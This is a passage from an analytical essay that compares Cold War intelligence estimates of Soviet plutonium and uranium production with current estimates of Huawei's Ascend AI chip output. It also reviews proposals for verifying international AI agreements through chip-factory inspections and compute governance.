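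The nearest Soviet parallel is the estimate of uranium ore supply. Analysts underestimated it partly because they did not expect the Soviet government to mine such poor deposits. Analysts today could make the opposite mistake by assuming that China will pay any price to make chips. But SMIC has shareholders, and *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that its net profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Defective chips also use up wafers that could have become phone processors.

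Foreign experience can still be a good starting point. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese immersion DUV machines will make 7-nanometer chips in large commercial quantities. Its two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038. It then lists reasons why China might be faster, including state funding, stolen designs and former ASML employees, and reasons why China might be slower, such as weaker suppliers. The forecast avoids mirror-imaging by treating ASML's timeline as a baseline that evidence can change. The report of mass production in July does not yet contradict the forecast, since it does not show Chinese machines making 7-nanometer chips in quantity.

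### What makes chips harder to estimate

Reprocessing plants released krypton-85 in a fixed proportion to the plutonium they separated, but chip factories release nothing in a fixed proportion to the number of working chips they make. Heat can reveal accelerators running in a data center, but not those stored in a warehouse.

Chips also lose value faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so Soviet plutonium from 1950 was still usable in 1990. If Huawei keeps to its plans, an Ascend 950 made in 2026 will have only a quarter of the performance of an Ascend 970 made in late 2028. Old errors therefore matter less for chips, but late corrections are also less useful. US analysts took about four years to suspect that centrifuges were replacing diffusion machines. In four years, the Ascend chips that analysts are now trying to count will be at least two generations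 old.

A simple count is also less informative for chips. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of accelerators, but Epoch AI puts it at less than 4 percent by computing power. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output would be nearly 200 times as large by computing power but 71 times as large by memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply data. The right unit for chips therefore depends on what they are used for, whereas all enrichment could be measured in SWU.

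Software problems make this worse. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Knowing the chips' exact theoretical performance would not have helped predict that failure.

### What makes them easier

Unlike the Soviet plants, SMIC publishes accounts every quarter. In November its co-chief executive also discussed how the company had shifted capacity toward Chinese customers, who provided 90.8 percent of its revenue. The accounts do not give Ascend output, but analysts can use them to estimate the fastest rate at which the whole company could plausibly be growing.

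Analysts can also buy Huawei's products and take them apart, which their Cold War predecessors couldn't do with a Soviet centrifuge. A teardown can reveal the size of the processor chips, the process used to make them, the type of memory and sometimes the manufacturer, but not the yield, because failed chips never leave the factory.

Equipment purchases also leave records. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from foreign toolmakers for *Selling the Forges of the Future* and found that most of the toolmakers' 2024 revenue from China came from state-owned companies. It also found that Chinese firms were buying advanced DUV machines that the rules barred only certain companies from receiving. A sales record can therefore show that a machine went to China without showing which factory now uses it.

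### Lessons others have drawn from nuclear verification

Researchers who study possible AI treaties have paid more attention to nuclear inspections than to Cold War estimates. Inspectors usually start by checking a country's own declaration, but US analysts had no declaration from the Soviet Union and have none from China now.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed test bans, US–Soviet arms limits and agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failure, although few countries had seriously tested it. Weaker systems did fail. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

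Baker concludes with "qualified optimism" about verifying rules on large-scale AI training. Governments could reduce the main difficulties to ones they had managed in nuclear arms control, but only if they prepare. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and a limited system that they could expand quickly. Baker also warns that governments may accept only less costly and less intrusive checks for AI, because they treat it as a lower priority.

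Baker's account also shows why satellites would not be enough. The first US–Soviet arms limits, in the 1970s, relied on satellites and other national intelligence because the Soviets rejected inspections. Those agreements limited large objects such as missile launchers, which are much harder to hide than a truckload of accelerators.

More recent papers therefore concentrate on the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year and judges that building a secret supply chain would be very difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) agrees that secret factories can't make the most advanced AI chips today. It adds that secret factories would become feasible if an agreement had to cover simpler chips, though hidden computing facilities would be even harder to find than the factories.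 The Soviet case supports concentrating on factories, because US intelligence eventually found every production center. But finding the centers did not reveal how much they produced, so chip inspectors would need access to production records and finished chips.

Other proposals would combine many kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the nuclear practice of checking a building's design during construction, and would use it to rule out hidden rooms for computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests interviewing hardware vendors and cooling technicians, and running sting operations against illegal chip sales. The record of the German returnees suggests that such witnesses would be good at identifying sites and equipment, but less useful for estimating current output.

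Supporters sometimes make the nuclear record sound better than it was. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits IAEA monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s. Baker points out that the safeguards then applied to Iran had not enabled inspectors to notice the plants, and that inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Baker's account is more convincing because it separates what routine inspections could detect from what inspectors confirmed after a tip.

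Inspectors can count chips, so a treaty that limits chips is less vulnerable to the most common objection, that AI has nothing comparable to measure. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have no equivalent for an AI system's capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about predicting harm.

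How much a chip limit would achieve is a separate question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, on the grounds that computing power largely determines what AI can do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, relays two weaknesses in that comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it, which they can't do with uranium.

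*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers another objection, that countries don't yet agree enough about the risks, by noting that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that governments expanded them later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that nuclear material and chips have much in common, including expensive production by a few suppliers, but cites a comparison of several technologies that found no single model fits AI.

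### Better ways to estimate

Chip estimates need methods that don't share the same inputs. Epoch AI converts its sales estimates into the wafers, packaging and HBM they would require, then compares the result with other figures for supply. This can catch impossible totals, but it is a weaker check when both sides rely on the same analysts. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis share figures for Chinese HBM, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between estimates of Soviet plutonium based on krypton-85 and on reactor histories. Data center cooling, toolmakers' sales and teardowns provide more independent checks. If two methods disagree, analysts should publish both results rather than an average like the one for uranium-235 in 1954.

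Ranges should be wide enough to cover wrong assumptions as well as bad measurements. The 1971 range for HEU was wide enough, but the one for plutonium was too narrow. Cold War growth forecasts were off by about 40 percent or more. A 40 percent error in the growth Epoch AI expects would put Huawei's 2026 output between 1.2 million and 1.8 million Ascend chips.

Analysts also have to keep looking for changes in technology. *Soviet Capabilities for Concealing Strategic Weapon Programs* predicted that US intelligence would detect new weapon systems only after years of development and might miss small additions entirely. Phones can give some warning of changes in chip technology. LogicFolding, for example, should appear in a phone about four years before it reaches an Ascend chip. The warning was much shorter for N+3, because Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR when TechInsights published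 its conclusions about the process.

Analysts who suspect a change should calculate how it would affect their estimate. In 1971 US analysts suspected that the Soviets had centrifuges, but their middle forecast showed no rise in annual HEU output. Analysts can now do a similar calculation for the memory in Huawei's accelerators. Huawei's plans through 2029 show no further use of slower memory, but Epoch AI notes that a severe shortage could change them. If Huawei used slower memory in all its new accelerators, the supply of processor chips would limit production to 1.44 million accelerators a year, based on the inputs used earlier for the 950DT.
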